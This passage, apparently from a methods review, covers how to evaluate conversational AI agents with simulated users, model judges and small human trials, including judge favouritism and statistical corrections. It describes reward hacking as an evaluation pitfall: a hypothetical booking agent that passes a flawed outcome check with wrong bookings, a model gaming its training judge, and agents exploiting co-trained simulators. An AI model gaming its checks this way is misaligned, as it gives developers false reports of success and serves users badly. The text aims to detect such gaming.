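The reference ranking comes from about 1,000 real sessions per agent, but it measures how users reacted, and users can be pleased with work that is wrong. A developer with only one agent can't use this level. To look for favouritism, the developer would have to run the co-trained simulator with other agents and compare its reactions, which means building part of a cross-play table.

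### Matching how conversations fail

Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, point out that a simulator can reproduce the success rate found with people even though its conversations fail for different reasons. They compared simulated conversations with 483 of the customer-service conversations that Zhou, Sun and colleagues had collected from people. For each failure, they used a language model to help decide whether the agent, the user or the environment was responsible, and what kind of mistake the agent had made. They reviewed the categories on three batches of 100 conversations, and the last batch needed one correction.

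The simulator RealUserSim, running on GPT-5.4 mini, came closest to the success rate measured with people, with a difference of less than 5 points. But the share of failures that were the user's fault differed from the human share by 38 points. Failures caused by the simulated user's errors can offset agent failures that only a real customer would have triggered, so the overall success rates can be similar even when the causes of failure differ.

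Kantharuban and Mueller's own method, CUE, converts a recorded conversation into a list of numbers describing the user's behavior, then converts that list into written instructions that any language model can follow. It can also generate new users by sampling new lists. With GPT-5.4 mini and newly generated users, CUE was 10 points off both the human success rate and the user's share of the failures. The total variation distance between the agent's errors with CUE and its errors with people was 0.18, compared with 0.24 for the same model without a persona.

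Results with other models were mixed. CUE reduced the error in the success rate from 21 points to 12 on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, but increased it from 21 points to more than 30 on a small Llama model. Every method did poorly at reproducing the particular mistake an agent had made with a particular customer, and the best score was 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

More human-sounding personas did not reliably help. On Gemini, the PPol method scored best on one measure of natural behaviour but missed the human success rate by 34 points. Kantharuban and Mueller note that this measure resembles the one PPol was optimised for, so part of its lead may come from that optimisation, as Goodhart's law would predict. All the human conversations in this comparison involved a single agent, so the study can't show whether a simulator that fails in the ways humans do would also rank several agents correctly.

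### A user who has to be asked

If the main danger is a simulated user who volunteers too much, one remedy is to make disclosure depend on what the agent does. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that offer emotional support. Each simulated user has a list of possible disclosures, sorted into surface facts, feelings and deep vulnerabilities, and five gates control how far down the list the user may go. The agent can open the next gate by accurately reflecting what the user feels, and it closes a gate if it judges or lectures the user. An open gate only permits the user to say something, so asking more questions doesn't guarantee more answers. A simulated traveller who gives each fact only when asked is a much simpler version of the same idea.

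Liu and colleagues fine-tuned language models to behave this way and had 12 companion agents talk to 100 simulated people in each of seven set-ups. No agent moved more than one place in the ranking when they repeated the reference set-up with a new random seed. When they removed the information about gates from the simulator's training data, some agents moved three places, but no agent's score changed detectably.

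Prompting GPT-5.1 to play the user had nearly the opposite effect. No agent moved by more than two places in the ranking, but the scores of all 12 rose, by 0.521 points. A developer who compared only the rankings could easily have missed the rise. Co-training might have a similar effect if it made the simulator easier for every agent, so developers should check both the rankings and the scores.

Only one of the five candidate simulators met both criteria, and its ranking of the agents had a rank correlation of 0.993 with the published leaderboard. That leaderboard came from a simulator of the same design, so the correlation shows that the result is repeatable but is little evidence that people would rank the agents the same way. Liu and colleagues also settled on the two criteria after seeing some of their results.

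In real conversations, people revealed deeper things more often after a gate would have opened, but the gates did not predict how much people eventually revealed. In a separate test, five members of the project team tried to tell a real person's next message from a simulated one, and mistook the simulated one for the real one in 37.8% of 360 judgements. They would have done so about 50% of the time if the imitation were perfect.

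### Judges that favour their relatives

The judge takes no part in the conversation, but it may belong to the same model family as the agent or the simulator. Favouritism is hard to measure because a judge that rates answers from its own family higher may be rating them accurately.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, dealt with this by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. They took models from four open-weight families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi), had every family judge answers from all four, and collected 9,312 judgements. No model judged its own answers. The Qwen judge rated Qwen's answers far higher than other families' answers, but the other judges also rated Qwen's answers highly. Qwen's answers got 62.0% of the available credit from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three, a difference of 7.6 points. The Yi judge also gave Yi's answers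 7.6 points more than the other judges did, although it seemed unbiased at first because Yi's answers were the weakest.

The advantage averaged 6.7 points across the four families (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4), ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Controlling for quality with people's verdicts on a subset of the answers did not reduce the effect.

Other studies found effects that vary much more. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to other models in their families but that Llama and Mistral judges did not. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) expresses favouritism as a ratio, where 1 means a judge is no more generous to its family than to other models. The ratio was 11.91 for GPT-5 on a programming benchmark but 0.72 for one Llama judge on health questions,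 which means that judge was harsher on its family. *UDA* (2025) reports that judges' bias towards their own answers ranged from −38% to +90% on one benchmark, relative to other judges. A developer therefore can't correct for favouritism by subtracting a standard number of points.

Favouritism of this kind matters most when a developer compares agents from different families. If the developer tests the same agent before and after training, the judge's preference for the agent's family affects both scores and should largely cancel out, though it might not if training makes the agent write more like the judge. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave more support to text they could predict easily, and that allowing for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. They don't claim that predictability causes the preference.

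The judge can also be related to the simulator, which may bias its grades of how human the simulated user seems. In *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026), several models graded the same simulated user, played by GPT-4o. Their average scores on one measure ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81, with GPT-4o giving the highest. GPT-4o may favour its own output or may just be a generous judge, and a comparison with one simulated user can't separate the two.

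### Separate judges for training and testing

A developer who trains an agent on a judge's scores should test it with a different judge, preferably from another model family, because the agent may have learned to tailor its replies to the first one.

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* shows how much a judge's scores can differ from people's preferences. The researchers used the same small Qwen model both as the model they trained and as the judge that supplied the reward. The judge's scores rose steadily to about 1.4 out of 2 for one version and 1.8 for a version that reasoned before answering. Two people then compared 100 of the model's replies with what a real speaker had said. They had preferred the model's reply 36.5% of the time before this training, but neither trained version won a single comparison. A model trained directly on what people had said, with no judge, won almost half.

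The paper did not test whether training with a different judge would have prevented this. A separate test judge can reveal such a failure, but it doesn't stop the agent from learning to get high scores from the training judge.

Some of the audits already separate these roles. Liu and colleagues used a DeepSeek judge because none of their trained simulators came from that family. They then had Claude regrade some of the conversations, and the comparisons they repeated led to the same conclusion. Jain and Sandhu left Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 out of the simulators they ranked because both had contributed to the grading criteria. However, they used Claude both to write and to apply the criteria, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

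A second judge won't help with errors that both judges make. For example, many judges are influenced by the order in which they see two answers. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order, the judges changed their choice in 55.4% of pairs. Testing both orders and averaging the results removes a simple preference for the first answer, but turns many comparisons into ties. Hathidara and colleagues recommend using several judges and checking how each one scores a real conversation against itself.

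A judge that agrees with people may still measure the wrong thing. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) compared the approval of judges and simulated users with a verifiable reward for customer-service agents, and found that approval did not track task success. They argue that checking a judge against human satisfaction doesn't solve this, because satisfaction was also unrelated to success. The choice of judge therefore matters most for work such as an essay or a logo, where the developer can't check success in a database.

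## Combining simulated and human tests in one evaluation

Outcome checks, held-out simulators and human trials each miss something, so it makes sense to combine them. In an invented example, a company has a hotel-booking agent and a simulator that plays travellers. It trained both on recorded bookings, then co-trained them, and now wants to know whether co-training made the agent better at serving real travellers.

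### What the parts have in common

Before testing, the company records where each part of the evaluation came from. P, Q and R stand for language models from three different developers.

| Part | Base model | Data | Prompt | Updated in co-training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | P | Recorded bookings | Company rules | Yes |
| Original simulator | P | The same recordings | Traveller's goal | No |
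| Co-trained simulator | P | The same recordings, then conversations with the agent | Traveller's goal | Yes |
| Held-out simulator A | Q | None added | Newly written | No |
| Held-out simulator B | R | Messages from another firm's customers | Newly written | No |
| Judge of politeness | Q | None added | Grading rules | No |
| Outcome check | None | Correct bookings | None | No, but it supplied the reward |
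| Test tasks | None | New goals, none of them in the recordings | None | No |

The original simulator was built from the same base model and recordings as the agent, so a gain with it would be weak evidence of a gain with other users. Simulators A and B are more useful because neither was used to train the agent and they have little in common with each other. The judge and simulator A both use model Q, so the judge may grade A's conversations differently from the rest. A judge from another model family would be safer.

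A less obvious problem is that the outcome check also supplied the training reward. Suppose the check ignores cancellation terms, and the agent has learned to book cheap non-refundable rooms for travellers who asked for free cancellation. The check will pass these bookings whether the test user is simulated or human, so somebody at the company should compare a sample of the final bookings with the travellers' goals by hand.

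A shared base model is a reason to look for favouritism, but it doesn't prove any. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark for agents that use tools, used a language model to judge how often each candidate simulator made mistakes in playing the user with several different agents. The simulator built on GLM-5.2 made no fewer mistakes with an agent built on the same model than with the others, so the developers adopted it. But a simulator could follow its instructions equally well with every agent and still forgive one agent's errors more readily, like the simulators in which Zhou, Hsu and colleagues planted favouritism. The company should also count how often each simulator accepts a wrong booking from each agent.

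### Two agents, four simulators and people

The company kept a copy of the agent from before co-training. It tests both versions with all four simulators and with people, using the same kind of tasks and the same outcome check. The table gives the success rates before co-training and three possible sets of rates afterwards. These are the true rates, which a real test could only estimate.

| User in the test | Before | After: gain everywhere | After: gain only when matched | After: gain with simulators but not people |
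|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original simulator | 70% | 81% | 71% | 81% |
| Co-trained simulator | 74% | 87% | 90% | 87% |
| Held-out simulator A | 72% | 84% | 72% | 84% |
| Held-out simulator B | 64% | 75% | 63% | 75% |
| People | 65% | 75% | 65% | 65% |

If the agent gains everywhere, it has improved by 10 points with people and by 11 to 13 with the simulators. The pair-specific gain, computed as for SGA-JRUD, is 2 points. With 2,000 conversations in each simulated pairing, its standard error would be about 1.8 points, so the gain could be due to chance. The company has good reason to release the new agent, but should tell customers to expect 75% success, not 87%.

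To find out whether updating the simulator helped, the company would still have to add a third agent, trained for the same length of time with the original simulator frozen.

If the gain is largely limited to the co-trained pair, a company that tested the original agent and simulator and then the co-trained ones would report a rise from 70% to 90%. Changing the agent alone accounts for 1 of those 20 points, and changing the simulator alone accounts for 4. The other 15 appear only when the co-trained agent and simulator are tested together. The new agent does about as well as the old one with the original simulator and with people, so it has probably picked up a habit that only the co-trained simulator responds to, without losing much. If it had stopped asking for dates, its success with people should have fallen.

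The simulated results in the last column are identical to those for a gain everywhere, so the company could not distinguish the two cases by running more conversations with these simulators or by calculating more carefully. The agent may have learned something that works on all four simulators but not on people, such as relying on a full list of requirements in the first message. The company could look for the cause in tasks where simulator A got its booking but a person did not.

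Suh and colleagues' trial came close to this pattern, with a clear gain across simulators but no detectable preference among people. Simulated participants in psychology experiments can mislead in a similar way. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, cite a comparison of 156 published experiments. Depending on the model, simulated participants produced statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant with people.

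Real results will often be less clear. If the agent gained 12 points with simulator A and none with B, the company should check its record of the two simulators. The gain with A should count for less because B learned from real customers' messages and A did not, although B might also have shown no gain because it failed to follow its instructions.

### How many people to recruit

The human row decides between the first and last patterns, so it has to be precise enough to distinguish 65% from 75%. For two separate groups of conversations, the usual formula for the number needed with each agent is

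n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With success rates of 0.65 and 0.75, the required sample is 7.84 × 0.415 / 0.01, or about 325 conversations with each agent. At the earlier price of $10 for four conversations, the total of 650 would cost about $1,600 before fees.

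The formula assumes that the conversations are independent. If each participant does four tasks and the correlation between results from the same person is 0.1, the company needs 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3 times as many conversations, or about 420 with each agent.

Testing both agents on the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed, because some bookings are hard for any agent. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives the formula for such paired designs, in which only the variance of the difference between the agents' results matters. If the two agents' results on the same task have a correlation of 0.3, about 230 tasks are enough. Each task should be done by a different person for each agent, since someone who has already booked a hotel will find the second attempt easier.

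A trial of this size can't rule out a small gain. If each agent had 325 conversations and 65% of travellers succeeded with each, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −7 to +7 points. The company could rule out an improvement of 10 points but not one of 5.

### Correcting a large simulated test with a small human one

Suppose the company can afford only 200 human conversations with the new agent. It draws 200 tasks at random and runs each one twice, once with a person and once with simulator A. The agent succeeds on 64% of the tasks with a person and 83% with the simulator. The company also runs 2,000 other tasks with simulator A alone, and the agent succeeds on 84% of them.

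Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine the three figures. The developer takes the result of the large simulated test and subtracts the error measured on the tasks run both ways:

84% − (83% − 64%) = 65%.

Survey statisticians have long used this calculation, which they call the "difference estimator". It is right on average however wrong the simulator is, because the simulator's bias appears in both the 84% and the 83% and cancels out. The same would hold for the co-trained simulator. The simulated score was 1 point lower on the 200 tasks than on the other 2,000, which suggests that the 200 were slightly harder than average, so the estimate rises from 64% to 65%.

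Whether this is worth doing depends on the variance. Write Y for the result with a person and f for the result with the simulator, each 1 for success and 0 for failure. With n tasks run both ways and N run only in simulation, the variances are

human data alone: Var(Y) / n
corrected estimate: Var(f − Y) / n + Var(f) / N.

The corrected estimate is more precise than one from human tests alone only if the simulator's errors vary less from task to task than the human results do. The correction removes any constant error, so the gain in precision depends on whether simulated and human tests succeed and fail on the same tasks.

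Suppose the 200 tasks turn out like this:

| | Person succeeds | Person fails |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator succeeds | 117 | 49 |
| Simulator fails | 11 | 23 |

The correlation between the two sets of results is 0.30. Var(f − Y) is 0.264, larger than Var(Y) at 0.230, so the correction makes the estimate less precise. With the company's 2,200 simulated conversations included, the standard error is 3.7 points, compared with 3.4 for the human data alone. At these success rates, the plain correction helps only if the correlation is above about 0.43. The correlation cannot exceed 0.60, because a simulator that succeeds on 83% of tasks must succeed on many where people fail.

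A later version of the method gives the simulator less weight when it predicts poorly. In Chen and colleagues' notation, the estimate is

average of Y + λ × (simulated average on the N tasks − simulated average on the n tasks).

A weight λ of 1 gives the plain correction and 0 gives the human data alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), which applies the method to automatic evaluation metrics, notes that any fixed weight keeps the estimate unbiased. The best weight is Cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(f)], and with it the variance becomes

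[Var(Y) / n] × [1 − ρ² × N / (n + N)],

where ρ is the correlation between Y and f. The company's best weight is about 0.35. The estimate is then 64.3%, with a standard error of 3.3 points, and the 2,200 simulated conversations are worth about 18 extra human ones.

When N is much larger than n, the number of human conversations needed falls by a fraction of roughly ρ². A correlation of 0.3 therefore reduces that number by about 9%, and a correlation of 0.7 reduces it by about half.

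### How well simulators predict individual results

Simulated and human results seem to rarely correlate strongly enough to greatly reduce the number of human conversations needed. Kantharuban and Mueller replayed human customer-service conversations with simulated users and checked whether the same ones succeeded. Their best agreement score was 0.62, where 1 is perfect and guessing at the right overall success rate gives about 0.5. That corresponds very roughly to a correlation of 0.25, which would reduce the number of human conversations needed by around 6%. Their simulator also had an advantage, because its instructions came from the completed conversation it was meant to reproduce.

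*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared the responses of real and simulated participants in 12 behavioural experiments. Each simulated participant was based on a real person's answers to more than 500 survey questions. After allowing for the experimental condition, the highest correlation between simulated and real responses was 0.26, and the median was 0.028. In one framing experiment, the simulated effect was fairly close to the human one (0.94 standard deviations against 0.76), but the correlation was 0.003. The simulator had roughly reproduced the average but could not predict who would differ from it. The correlation would have to exceed 0.32 for simulated participants to replace even a tenth of a human sample.

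Robots are easier to simulate than people. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) tested a robot arm picking up objects in reality and in a physics simulator. Each sample included 60 tests run both ways. When the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.72, adding simulated tests reduced the number of real tests needed by over 25%. With a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was over 20%, and in a third set-up, with a correlation of about −0.05, there was none. These savings are smaller than ρ² would suggest, probably because the method used the unweighted correction and cautious intervals designed for small samples.

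Badithela and colleagues also raised the correlation with little extra effort. For each real starting position, they ran the simulation from 20 nearby positions and averaged the results. A single simulated conversation depends partly on luck, so the booking company could likewise run each task ten times with simulator A and use the share of successes as its prediction.

With few human conversations, the weighted version can also do worse than the human data alone, because the developer has to estimate the weight from the same small sample. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed data, the method helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human results. This threshold is 0.07 with 200 results and 0.24 with 20. Success and failure are not normally distributed, so these figures are only a guide. They add that using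 the same results to choose the weight and calculate the interval tends to make the interval too narrow. To correct this, they split the human results in half, use each half to set the weight for the other, and average the two estimates.

Some tasks have no database to check the result against. If the company's agent planned whole holidays, for example, people might rank several agents' plans instead. *PRISM-X* (2026) ran a ranking experiment with people and two simulated versions of it. In one version, simulated users ranked the conversations that people had held. In the other, they held their own conversations before ranking the agents. Comparing both versions with the human rankings can help a developer tell whether the simulated users judge differently from people or lead the agents into different conversations. Any correction based on such rankings would estimate people's preferences,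 not task success.

### Keeping the final tests out of development

During co-training, the company must decide when to stop and which version to keep. If it uses simulators A and B or the human tasks to make these decisions, those simulators or tasks are no longer independent tests. Suppose it tries 20 versions that all have a true success rate of 65% with people, and tests each one in a separate sample of 200 human conversations. The highest score will be about 71% on average, by luck alone.

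With larger samples, the highest score depends less on luck. If each version had 2,000 simulated conversations, the highest score among 20 equally good versions would be only about 2 points too high. But larger samples don't help if some versions exploit a fault in simulator A, because choosing by A's scores favours those versions however many conversations are run. The company should therefore use another simulator, set aside for development, to choose a version, and then run A, B and the human trial once, on that version only.

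If the final results are disappointing and the company resumes training, it will probably use what it learned from those tests. The tests then become development tests, and the next version needs new human tasks and at least one new simulator.

The correction has a similar requirement. Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the predictor is independent of the human data. If the company rewrote simulator A's prompt until its results matched people's on the 200 tasks, the gap between simulated and human results would shrink more on those tasks than on the other 2,000. The correction would then subtract too little, and the corrected estimate would be too high.

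The company also can't assume that a gap measured for one agent will hold for the next. Suppose another round of co-training raises success with simulator A from 84% to 89%. Subtracting the old gap of 19 points gives an estimate of 70% with people, but this is right only if the gap has not changed, and a growing gap is what the company is trying to detect. Hullman and colleagues call the general habit "validate-then-simulate" and argue that a good match in one setting can't rule out systematic bias in another. Suh and colleagues warn that a simulator has to stay realistic as the agent's behaviour changes during training.

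The company should therefore repeat the human check whenever it retrains the agent, including with an updated simulator. If it changes only a test simulator, it can run the new one on the tasks that people have already done. A change in the customers also matters because, as Wang and colleagues point out, applying a correction from one population to another needs extra assumptions about how similar the two are.

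A small repeat check will often miss modest changes in the gap between success rates with the simulated user and with people. If each check runs the same 200 tasks with both, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 14 percentage points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The second check is therefore better used as a new estimate of success with people than as evidence that the old correction still applies.

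### What a report should disclose

Readers can judge the company's score only if they have a record of the models, data, prompts and updates that the agent and simulator share. The report should state which simulator each test used and give exact model versions, since a hosted model may change between tests. It should also include the whole table, not just the matched score, with the number of conversations behind each figure.

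Combined scores can also hide differences among their parts. Zhou, Sun and colleagues rated 31 simulators on an index of human likeness. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest, with 76 out of 100 overall but 45 on communication style. The researchers therefore report the parts of the index as well as the total. For the booking agent, success, politeness and the number of questions asked should also be reported separately.

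For the human trial, readers need to know who took part, how many tasks each person did, what instructions stayed on the screen and which conversations the company discarded. They also need to know what the outcome check doesn't cover and how many mistakes somebody found by reading the bookings by hand. If the company used a correction, it should give the uncorrected human result, the correlation and the weight next to the corrected figure.

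The company should also report how many versions it tried and how often it used each final test. If the 200 human conversations were the only ones it ran, the main figure for the new agent should be its 64% success rate with people (95% interval: 57% to 71%). The 84% with simulator A and the 87% with the co-trained simulator should appear beside it, labelled as simulated.
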